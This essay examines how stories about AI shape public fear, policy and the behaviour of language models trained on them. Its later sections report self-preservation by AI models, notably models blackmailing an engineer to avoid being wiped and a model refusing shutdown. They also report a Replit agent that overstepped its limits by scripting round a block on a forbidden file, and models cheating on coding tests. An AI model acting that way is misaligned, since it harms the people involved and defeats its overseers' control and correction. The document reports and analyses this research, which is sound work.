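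*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) offers a design that could be adapted to test whether films change public opinion. Participants gave their views on AI, read a packet of articles, which in one condition were about large-scale disasters, and then gave their views again. Replacing the articles with a film and questioning participants again some months later would be more useful than another survey of what people have seen.

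### Countries with different stories

If Western films caused the fear of AI, people in countries with friendlier stories ought to be less afraid. *Great Expectations?*, a study of what people expect from social robots, notes that evil robots are more popular in Western cultures than in Japan, where robots also appear as heroes. Cave and colleagues, citing the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, report that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about having an AI as a friend. In Britain, 30 per cent were concerned by that idea and 11 per cent excited.

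This fits the theory, but Japan differs from Britain in more than its fiction. It has a large robotics industry and an ageing population that needs help. Comics such as *Astro Boy*, about a heroic robot child, may have made readers fond of robots, or readers who already liked robots may have bought the comics. *Terminator 2* was also popular in Japan.

Evidence from China has a similar weakness. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Nathaniel Ming Curran and colleagues, whose study Pintér reviews, found that the Chinese press presented the program as less of a threat than the American press did. They attribute this partly to the lack of a tradition of apocalyptic AI in Chinese science fiction. But they studied newspapers, and Chinese newspapers answer to a government that wants the country to lead in AI, so the coverage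 may reveal little about what readers thought.

### Opinion since ChatGPT

Nearly all these surveys predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022. Until then, most people knew AI mainly from what others said about it. Since then, as NatCen (2025) observes in its report on British social attitudes, people have been dealing with AI directly.

Vicsek and Pinter can show some of the difference, because they held half their interviews in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. Students in the earlier group often relied mainly on science fiction to imagine the future of AI. The later group drew more on their own use of ChatGPT and similar programs, and worried more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. Some students thought that using these programs exposed the films' exaggerations, while others wondered what would come next if a computer could already talk so well. Thirty interviews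 in each period can't establish how common either reaction is.

Many Americans now fear AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In a poll of 2,064 adults by Politico and Public First the same month, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Nearly half wanted to pause AI development.

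Ten years earlier, Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reported that 36 per cent of the British public thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. These figures don't show that fear has doubled, because the surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, and it is easier to be concerned about a potential threat than to believe in one.

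YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 the figure was 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives. Both groups could watch the same Terminator films, so the films can't easily explain why only liberals became more worried. Recent politics and liberals' view of the companies that make AI seem likelier causes. If the films had made liberals readier to believe new warnings, they should have done the same for conservatives.

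The fear that Americans express most often, that people will misuse AI, didn't come from the films either. In the Terminator films, nobody uses Skynet against other people. In a survey of 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm humans, but even more worried that other people would misuse it. Quinnipiac also found that misuse worried more people.

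## How officials, campaigners and company heads have used the stories

Surveys can't easily show how a film affected millions of viewers, but a single person can say which film he had in mind. Generals, campaigners and the heads of AI companies have all named science fiction stories in public. Some took only a name from a story, others used a story as an argument, and occasionally someone acted because of one. The best-documented case of action concerns computer security and began when a president watched a film.

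### Reagan and *WarGames*

In *WarGames* (1983), the American military gives a computer control of its missiles after too many officers fail to launch theirs in a drill. David Lightman, a teenager looking for new computer games, accidentally dials into the machine and starts what he thinks is a game. The computer almost launches the real missiles.

*WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983, and President Reagan saw it at Camp David the next day. One of its writers, Lawrence Lasker, had known the Reagans since childhood. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*, he explains that he arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan. Mark Weinberg, a press officer who was in the room, remembers that nobody spoke at the end until Mrs Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?"

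According to *Dark Territory*, the journalist Fred Kaplan's history of cyber war, Reagan was discussing missiles and arms talks with his advisers and sixteen members of Congress on 8 June 1983 when he put down his index cards and told them the plot of the film *WarGames*. Some of the legislators tried not to smile. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether somebody could really break into the military's most sensitive computers. Vessey's staff passed the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's link with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. A week later Vessey told the President that "the problem is much worse than you think". After a series of memos and meetings, Reagan signed a directive on computer security, NSDD-145, on 17 September 1984. It put the NSA's director in charge of protecting the government's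 systems.

There is good evidence that the film prompted Reagan's question and that the question prompted Vessey's answer, but it is less certain that the answer led to the directive. Kaplan writes that the question set off the work, and the timing fits, since the group that drafted the directive first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan asked it. But a CIA routing slip filed with the draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), describes the group's job as rewriting a November 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. Neither the draft nor the final text mentions the film. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) gives a different reason for the policy, which is that foreign nations were already exploiting such systems and that terrorists and criminals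 could do the same.

Officials rarely cite a film as the reason for a policy, so the film's absence from the documents proves little. The slip also contains some evidence of the film's influence. The CIA officer notes that the draft adds computers to a policy about telecommunications, which "significantly changes the scope", and Reagan had asked about computers. However, the NSA, which prepared the first draft, had its own reasons for wanting authority over them. It seems most likely to me that officials would have revised the old directive sooner or later, and that the film hurried them and drew the President's attention to computers.

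Willis Ware, an engineer who had helped to design software for NORAD, had given the same warning as WarGames in a 1967 paper, which explained that anyone with the right skills could break into a computer network and move around in it. The chief scientist of the network that the Pentagon was then building begged his superiors not to burden his team with security. When Lasker and his co-writer asked Ware whether their plot was plausible, he told them that some officers left a line into NORAD's computer open so that they could work from home at weekends. The film brought his warning to the President sixteen years after the paper. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this "the WarGames effect".

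Congress also used *WarGames*. In 1983 the authorities caught the 414s, a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into real computers. *Attacks on computers*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, records several days of hearings and six House bills on computer crime that year. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that members watched clips from the film at important hearings, where it was treated as a realistic picture of the threat. As an argument, the film was slightly misleading, because dishonest employees who already had access to computers were a much greater risk than outsiders like Lightman. The first federal law against hacking followed in 1984.

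Congress later objected to the directive. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, didn't want a spy agency overseeing civilian computers, and his bill took that power away. According to MEL Magazine, privacy concerns also stopped the directive's main committee from ever forming. Even so, the Systems Security Steering Group issued its *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* under the directive in 1986.

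*WarGames* also warned against giving a computer control of missiles, but that warning had no comparable result. General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD, told the film's writers that he agreed with it, because the Pentagon kept pressing him to speed things up by taking people "out of the loop". But the directive covers interception and break-ins, not the control of weapons. A hacker who advised the writers credits the film with putting more people back in charge of the weapons, but offers no evidence. Weinberg denies that any film changed Reagan's views on nuclear weapons, which Reagan had formed long before. *WarGames* therefore shows that a film can affect policy on computers, but not that this film affected policy on intelligent machines.

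The case for a film's influence on Joe Biden is weaker. In 2023 he watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI, at Camp David, and that October he signed an executive order on AI. Bruce Reed, the aide who watched it with him, told reporters that the film would have given Biden plenty more to worry about if he hadn't been worried already. By Reed's account, the film at most reinforced concerns Biden already had, and the White House had been negotiating with AI companies before it came out.

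### Terminators in the argument about weapons

In 2016 General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, began to speak of a "Terminator conundrum". Kellman and Bahr (2026), in *James Cameron tried to warn us*, explain it as the problem of machines that can decide to kill, and then do so, before people have agreed on the rules. Selva compared such a machine to a Terminator with "no conscience". He thought crude versions already existed. "It's not terribly refined, not terribly good. But it's here," he said, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Pentagon is worrying about Terminator coming true*. He wanted a "very bright line" against designs that relieve people of the decision to use force.

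Selva took the name for the problem, but not the policy, from the film. Since November 2012 the Defense Department had required weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

Selva used the films differently in a talk at Georgetown University, reported by the defence news site C4ISRNET. He said that the military wanted narrow AI, which learns one particular task, and not general AI. His example of general AI was the T-1000 from *Terminator 2*, which he called a self-aware machine that "thinks it knows what's right and what's wrong". In the film the T-1000 shows no interest in right and wrong, and the problem with the Terminator that Selva had described earlier was that it had no conscience. The comparison also makes the weapons that the military does want look less dangerous than they are. A drone that can only recognise tanks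 and fire at them is narrow AI, but it could still mistake a family's truck for a tank and kill the people inside.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of humanitarian and human rights groups, started its public work in 2013. Its name sounds like a film title but doesn't refer to any film. The campaign wants a treaty to ensure that people keep control over the use of force. Its members argue that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, that it may mistake civilians for soldiers, and that nobody may be answerable when it does. Even a perfectly obedient machine would raise these problems. The phrase "killer robots" barely moved opinion in Young and Carpenter's experiment, so the name has probably brought the campaign more publicity than support.

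The computer scientist Stuart Russell helped to make a new film instead of borrowing an old one. *Slaughterbots* (2017), made with the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, was shown at a United Nations meeting on weapons in Geneva. In it, unknown attackers kill politicians and students with tiny drones that carry cameras and explosive charges and can recognise faces. The drones do exactly as they are told. Russell explains at the end that engineers could build such weapons by combining existing technologies. This is a fairer way to argue from fiction, because he states the claim outside the story, where other experts can dispute it.

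James Cameron, who now warns about AI himself, told the Canadian broadcaster CTV in 2023 that he had warned people in 1984 and they hadn't listened. Kellman and Bahr doubt that he meant *The Terminator* as a warning, and his account of the nightmare that inspired the film supports their view.

Cameron's present argument is better than the film's, however. BroBible's *James Cameron Warns Military Use Of AI Could Lead To ‘Terminator-Style Apocalypse’* quotes his prediction of an arms race in which each side builds AI weapons because the other will. Computers would then fight too fast for people to intervene or de-escalate. In 2025 he told *Rolling Stone* that the danger extended to nuclear weapons. He acknowledged that decisions may be needed too quickly for people to make them, and that human mistakes have nearly started wars. The President gives the same reason for building Colossus. Cameron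 recognises the strength of that argument but doesn't accept that a machine should therefore be in control.

Cameron's argument doesn't require a computer to become conscious or to want anything. He would have a smaller audience without *The Terminator*, but his argument would be just as strong. He also doesn't oppose AI in general. According to Newser's *James Cameron Warns of 'Terminator-Style Apocalypse'* (2025), he sits on the board of Stability AI, a company known for its image generator, and sees benefits in the technology for visual effects and budgets.

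### "Skynet Day" and Congress

Kellman and Bahr report that 22 July 2026 became known as "Skynet Day" because an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face. The incident only loosely resembles the story, in which Skynet attacks because its operators try to switch it off. According to Melanie Mitchell, OpenAI's operators weren't paying enough attention to try this with their model.

In September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the incident, titled "Rogue AI". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) mentions no film in its account of the hearing, and the arguments it reports don't depend on science fiction. Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, compared AI to any other faulty product and wanted its makers to pay for the harm it does. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked for more public information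 about incidents. He warned that companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems because people can't keep up. The Democrat Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge because a company could stop being morally bound.

Hopeful references to the stories are just as slight. Associated Press' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House roundtable in April at which the Republican Eric Burlison heard how a company had automated its factories and called it "the closest thing to Star Trek I've ever seen". He later asked what districts should do to attract AI firms. Another Republican, Eli Crane, asked the panel whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction", without referring to a film.

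### Whether the references trivialise the danger

Critics usually complain that these references make a serious danger sound silly. Reagan's listeners did smile at his plot summary, and a few months earlier opponents of his missile defence plan had named it "Star Wars" to make it sound childish. Defenders reply that everybody understands a film immediately. Kirby found that the scientists who advised on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two 1998 films about objects that threaten to strike the Earth, wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" around the subject, and he credits the films with helping to bring about public hearings.

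The references can also direct attention to the wrong problem, which seems to me the more serious objection. Israel's military has used a program called Lavender, which searches intelligence data and, according to an officer who used it, ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. One internet user joked that Skynet had arrived with a pleasant name. But Skynet chooses its own victims, while the Israeli military says that its analysts examine each target independently. Outsiders need to know how long the analysts spend on each name and how often they reject one, but someone looking out for Skynet may be satisfied that a human is involved and never ask.

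Reagan avoided this mistake by asking someone who could find out the answer. Vessey's reply was about the Pentagon's own computers, and after that the discussion no longer depended on the film. Selva's reference to the T-1000, by contrast, let him set aside the difficult cases by comparing them with an impossible one.

### What company heads borrow

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI "Machines of Loving Grace". The phrase comes from Richard Brautigan's poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace" (1967), which imagines a "cybernetic meadow" where people, freed from work, live among animals while machines watch over them. Readers disagree about whether Brautigan was serious, as they did about Butler.

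"Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei's essay, takes little beyond its title from Richard Brautigan's poem. Amodei predicts that AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten, basing this on how experiments and clinical trials work. He also complains that people often discuss such futures in a "sci-fi" tone, which leads others to take them less seriously.

Near the end of his essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses a novel as an argument. In Iain M. Banks's *The Player of Games*, a champion from the Culture defeats an empire at the game that decides who rules it. Amodei takes this to illustrate how fairness and cooperation can win even in a contest designed to reward ruthlessness. Banks chose the outcome, so the novel isn't evidence that they win in reality. The example is also awkward because the Culture used blackmail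 to recruit its champion.

Reason notes that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok takes its name from a Martian word in Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land* that means to understand something completely. Musk's rocket company SpaceX named two of its landing ships *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*, after spaceships in Iain Banks's *The Player of Games*. In 2018 Musk called himself a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". In 2023, in a public conversation with the British prime minister Rishi Sunak after Britain's summit on AI safety, he recommended Banks's Culture novels as the best picture of a future with AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also praised them as a vision of life after very capable AI arrives.

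Banks was a socialist, and he summed up the Culture's politics as "socialism within, anarchy without". Musk's enthusiasm for the Culture is genuine, but the names of his ships are not a reliable guide to his plans. In 2014 he also drew on a less hopeful story, *The Terminator*, when he told CNBC that he had invested in an AI company partly to keep an eye on a dangerous technology.

Musk's company xAI trains Grok on a huge computer in Memphis called Colossus, which is also the name of the computer that takes over the world in the film. Given this record, the film may have inspired the name, but no source settles it. TechRadar's *xAI cluster is now the most powerful AI training system* (2024) points out the shared name without saying whether the two are connected. Musk may have meant only that a machine with 100,000 chips is very big, or he may have had in mind the wartime codebreaking computer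 or the statue at Rhodes. A shared name is unreliable evidence of influence. Britain launched its first Skynet military satellite in 1969, fifteen years before *The Terminator*.

In May 2024, on the day that OpenAI demonstrated a more natural speaking voice for ChatGPT, its chief executive Sam Altman posted the single word "her", the title of Spike Jonze's 2013 film about a man who falls in love with his computer's operating system, voiced by Scarlett Johansson. A week later Johansson said that she had turned down Altman's request to voice the product, and cited his post as a sign that one of its voices resembled hers on purpose. OpenAI withdrew the voice, but said that another actress had recorded it and denied any imitation.

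## What stories about AI do to AI systems trained on them

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. That text includes science fiction, film summaries, fan discussions of HAL 9000 and many essays about whether AI will kill everyone. Some researchers suspect that a model behaves badly partly because its training text describes AIs behaving badly. They call this hypothesis self-fulfilling misalignment.

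### How a story could affect a model

Companies train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in huge amounts of text. To do this well, it has to learn what different speakers are likely to say next, whether they are lawyers, pirates or rebellious computers. In post-training, the company gives it examples of good answers and rewards it for producing more of them, until it reliably responds as a helpful assistant.

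If a thousand passages in the pretraining text show somebody about to switch off an AI, and the AI resists in 800 of them, a model that had learned only to predict text would continue a new passage of this kind with resistance about 80 per cent of the time. This could be true even if the thousand passages were a tiny share of the training text, because the prediction depends mainly on similar passages. Resistance is probably over-represented in them, because stories usually depend on conflict.

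The character a model imitates may be human rather than a machine. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) explains a chatbot's talk of wanting to survive as role-play, usually of a human character. People in novels, memoirs and news reports want to go on living, so a model could learn to plead for its life without any science fiction in its training data.

Post-training should override such habits where it gives the model clear examples of what to do. The hypothesis matters most in unfamiliar situations, where the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining about how an AI usually acts.

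### Turner's warning and the HAL passage

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout (2025), set out the hypothesis in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. His main example was a blog post rather than a film. He wrote that training a powerful model to predict a post arguing that powerful models will probably have bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt them. He wanted researchers to measure the effect, compare remedies on small models and then try the best ones at an AI company.

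People who warn about AI are in an awkward position, since their warnings may be part of the problem. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, asked Turner to make clear that people should still discuss the danger openly. In an added note, Turner wrote that pessimists shouldn't stop sharing their opinions, and that their silence would make no difference among trillions of other words.

Other readers objected that a very capable AI would work out how to deceive people, whatever its makers had left out of its training. Turner replied that he was concerned with the inclination to deceive and wasn't trying to hide the idea of deception, since someone can know how fraud works without being inclined to commit it.

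Turner also cited some evidence involving HAL. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) estimated which training passages contributed most to a given answer. The method approximates how the answer's probability would change if the training text contained one more copy of a passage. In one case, an assistant was told that an experiment was over and asked to consent to being shut down. It refused, saying that it enjoyed living and learning.

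The most influential passage found for a model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) was a scene between HAL and Dr Chandra, recognisably from Clarke's *2010: Odyssey Two*. This is a rare documented link between a particular novel and something an AI system wrote. HAL doesn't refuse anything in the scene, and he continues the countdown that will let the crew leave while saying he is sorry they can't stay. If the passage did shape the model's answer, the model picked up HAL's loneliness rather than rebellion.

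The next passages on the list aren't about AI. In one, a man dying of thirst in a desert is too weak to move away from a snake. In another, the brain, stomach and bowels of a chronically ill person argue about how to get through the day. A reader of Turner's post pointed out that he had quoted only the HAL scene, and that the desert passage suggests the model would understand self-preservation even without stories about computers.

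Grosse and colleagues caution that they searched only a fraction of the training text, so they may have missed more influential passages. Their calculations also covered only pretraining, although the model that gave the answer had been through post-training. They found that influence usually spreads over many passages, so removing one novel would probably change little.

### Training models on different text about AI

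The direct way to test the hypothesis is to train several models that differ only in how their training text portrays AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Others learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions and behaved either badly or well. These documents included science fiction passages, film plots, research papers, news articles, lectures and textbook chapters.

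The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. In one question, drawn from the forecast *AI 2027*, the model has to design its successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers want, or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned answer. For the last column, the researchers put every model through the same post-training and told it that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

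| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned answers before post-training | Misaligned answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad examples added only at the very end | 74% | 43% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good examples added only at the very end | 1% | 9% |

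Good examples made by far the biggest lasting difference. They also helped on questions from a textbook for which the researchers had written no documents. The rate on these questions fell from 40 per cent to 6 per cent before post-training, so the model hadn't simply memorised the answers.

The evidence about bad examples is more mixed. Random guessing would give the misaligned answer half the time, so 45 and 51 per cent are both close to chance, and the bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions. The model trained on bad examples only at the very end gives much clearer evidence of harm, because it chose the misaligned answer 74 per cent of the time, well above chance.

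After post-training, the model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it. This result is mildly reassuring about novels and film summaries, which are also scattered through pretraining. But the filtered model still chose fewer misaligned answers than the ordinary one, 28 per cent against 34, which suggests that ordinary text about AI has some lasting effect.

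Tice and colleagues' filter removed much more than fiction. It deleted any document that mentioned HAL 9000 or Skynet, but also any that mentioned OpenAI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a term such as "large language model", or contained a word like "robot" along with "kills" or "dangerous". The blocklist had 32 entries for fictional machines and 151 for general AI terms. It caught about 9 per cent of the pretraining text, including a news report on a public meeting at Carnegie Mellon University about the ethics of military AI. The fall from 45 to 31 per cent therefore shows the effect of removing nearly all discussion of AI, and nobody can tell how much of the fall came from removing the stories.

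Tice and colleagues tested fiction separately, but only as a way to improve a model's behaviour. They rewrote thousands of out-of-copyright stories to include a kind and reliable AI, giving Huckleberry Finn an AI companion, for instance. They also trained a model on nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being identified by a special symbol. Both sets of stories worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes decisions. The researchers think this may be because most of a novel is about plot, scenery and other people, or because a small model can't apply the example of a kind companion to a decision about sabotaging its successor. The documents about high-stakes decisions also resembled the test questions much more closely than the stories did.

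If a model learns little from long stories about kind machines, it may also learn little from long stories about cruel ones. This is only a guess, because the experiment didn't include frightening novels.

The tests were also limited because choosing between two written answers is much easier than carrying out a long task. The researchers say that their results measure tendencies, not what a model would do if it could act. Good examples also did not protect the models from later damage. When the researchers trained all of them on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice or dangerous sports tips, every one began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

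### Anthropic's blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic researchers placed models from many developers in invented dilemmas, some of which gave the model a chance to blackmail somebody. In one, the model has the goal of serving American interests and access to a company's email. It reads that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96 per cent of trials, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.

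The models' reasoning often followed the argument for instrumental self-preservation. One wrote that it had to act because "my decommissioning would end my ability" to serve American interests. Its words alone don't show whether it imitated this reasoning from a story or an essay, or worked it out from the goal the researchers had given it.

In the longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, with no tasks in which the model used tools and acted by itself. They think the model treated the blackmail test as the start of a dramatic story and continued it with the behaviour it expected of an AI.

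In a test scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI had another name than when it was called Claude, though it still misbehaved at quite a high rate under its own name. This fits the idea that post-training had attached good behaviour to a character called Claude, and that the model partly stopped playing that character when it took another name. But the result doesn't show where the model learned how the other characters behave.

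Next, Anthropic's researchers had a model write stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, the company's document on how Claude should behave. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other tests. The researchers trained one model on 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these stories and then on ordinary conversations, and another only on the conversations. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less in the tests. In a larger experiment, which combined documents about the constitution with stories about good AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

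The researchers later added about 12,000 stories that described the AI's thoughts as well as its actions. The characters set sensible boundaries, coped with criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding these to the earlier documents cut the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure which feature of the stories mattered, and say any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked as well.

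These experiments are good evidence that fiction written for the purpose can improve a model. They are much weaker evidence that older fiction made it worse, because a remedy can work without undoing the original cause. The same researchers got an even better result without stories about AI, by training a model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Only 3 million tokens of this material reduced misbehaviour to about 1 per cent, averaged over three tests. That improvement does not show that a lack of such advice caused Claude to resort to blackmail.

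### How the explanation became a headline

Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories", but they hadn't tested this by removing science fiction from any model's training. Anthropic's shorter public account attributes the behaviour to pretraining, and to post-training that failed to discourage it, without blaming science fiction.

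The company made a stronger claim on X, where it said it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That describes plenty of fiction, but also many news articles, research papers and warnings from people who worry about AI.

News organisations mostly focused on fiction. Euronews used the headline *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026). Ars Technica's headline was *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), although the article quotes the cautious phrase "most likely learned". The Next Web (2026) mentioned Reddit threads about Skynet and fan fiction about HAL 9000, neither of which appears in Anthropic's account, but it also listed nonfiction, namely "earnest think-pieces about misalignment".

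The gap in training for tool use is the better-supported part of the explanation and the part that Anthropic could fix, although a headline about HAL is easier to write.

### OpenAI's attempt to repeat the result

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, tested how well Tice and colleagues' results hold up in a larger model and in more realistic situations. The researchers made three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about AIs behaving well, another on the same number about AIs behaving badly, and the third on neither. They then trained all three to solve math and coding problems, leaving out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

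On the two-answer questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. That order mostly disappeared in conversation tests, which covered deception, removing safety checks, blackmail and other behavior. In these tests, the copy trained on bad examples usually did about as well as the one trained on good examples. It did better on one test of concern for human wellbeing, and the copy trained on good examples had a clear advantage only on blackmail. Both copies matched or beat the one that had seen no documents.

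The researchers also gave the models tasks, including coding problems they could pass only by cheating. The three copies' average results on these tests were indistinguishable. Further training on problem-solving changed the models' behaviour more than the documents had.

This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, under which bad examples should have made the model worse. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of AI misbehaviour, good or bad, may make the subject more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more efficiently later. But its researchers also think their documents may have been too few or come too late in training. The documents could also have made the models better at recognising tests, which would look the same as better behaviour.

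Differences in the documents and in the later training help reconcile OpenAI's results with Anthropic's. Anthropic's documents explained the reasons for good behaviour and described Claude's character in detail, while OpenAI's used invented cases about AIs in general. Anthropic's improvements survived further training meant to make the model harmless, whereas OpenAI's further training was meant to make its model good at solving problems. So a document's effect seems to depend on what the company teaches the model afterwards.

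### Whether post-training matters more

*AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, describes a misaligned AI, and readers complained that publishing it might help bring one about. The group replied in 2025 with *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, arguing that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does.

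Its main example was Claude 4. Claude cares about animal rights, apparently because its makers do, although most fictional robots and most people who write on the internet don't. It mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. The forecasters also expected post-training to use a growing share of computing power, and therefore probably to have a growing influence on what models value, though they admitted they had no formal argument for the last step.

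They expected the greater danger to come from training on difficult problems, which could teach a model to value success above the rules. They described a coding agent at the software company Replit that kept trying to edit a file after its users had told it not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a script to get round the block, then tried to persuade people to make the change. Science fiction does not seem necessary to explain this behaviour.

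The forecasters addressed the best experimental evidence then available, an Anthropic study in which Hu and colleagues trained one version of Claude on fake documents in which Claude often cheats on its tasks, and another on documents in which it never does. The first version cheated more. But the extra cheating nearly vanished after ordinary post-training that targeted the model's behaviour, and the documents had been much more prominent in training than a stray web page would be.

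Later evidence supports the AI Futures Project's claim that post-training dominates in ordinary conversation, which post-training covers most thoroughly. But Claude 4 was a poor example, because Claude Opus 4, from the same family, committed the blackmail in a situation its post-training hadn't covered. According to Kutasov and colleagues, pretraining matters most when post-training leaves gaps.

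Another experiment suggests that early training can have lasting effects when later training is designed to build on it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a model write short comments on about 10 per cent of their pretraining documents, in the voice of an assistant with good values. Models trained on these comments from the beginning followed the intended values more closely, and made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, than models trained on them only near the end. On the dilemmas, the advantage grew from about 4 percentage points to 19 with a larger model and more text, but it shrank when post-training taught a different kind of assistant. The comments weren't stories, so the result is evidence about when to teach values, not about the effects of fiction.

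The practical part of the AI Futures Project's reply holds up well. One more scenario adds very little to the text that AI systems are trained on, and if AI stories do turn out to be harmful, companies can filter their data much more easily than everyone else can stop writing. The forecasters added that the hypothesis would be good news if true, because companies could then write a million stories about AIs that behave well. Anthropic has since started to do something similar. Finally, the forecasters wrote that "we've already failed" if the safety of a superintelligence ever depends on odd details of what it has read.

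### What nobody has tested about novels and films

The evidence that text about AI can change a model's behaviour is now fairly strong, particularly when the text is new, plentiful and close to the situation that researchers test. It is much weaker for *2001* or *The Terminator*. A language model mostly learns about a film from scripts, reviews, plot summaries and forum arguments, and no experiment described here has separated the effects of these, or of novels, from those of everything else people write about AI.

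Under the right conditions, stories can affect how an AI trained on them behaves. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking other people for advice. None of the stories contained an AI. In 100 of them, the adviser responded to an insult by slipping harmful advice into an otherwise friendly answer. The trained model then gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite.

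A model can also pick up preferences that characters never state. In a second experiment, the stories used body language to hint that a helpful character disliked spreadsheet work, though the character never complained and gave good advice. After training on these stories, a different model, Kimi-K2.6, chose a spreadsheet task over comforting somebody 16 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent after training on stories with no such hints.

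The third result bears most directly on fictional machines. When the researchers mixed stories about helpful people with stories about dismissive ones, the assistant took on the helpful characters' odd habits about five times as often. It seems to learn most from characters who resemble it. If that holds for published fiction, an assistant may be unlikely to imitate Skynet, which never speaks in the first two films. HAL would be a more worrying example, because he is polite, competent and eager to help until he is threatened with disconnection.

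That is speculation, because the stories in these experiments differed from novels. They were 500 to 1,000 words long, had no real plot and repeated the same situation thousands of times. The researchers also gave finished models a short burst of extra training on them, whereas *2001* is one book among millions, mixed in with the rest of a model's training data.

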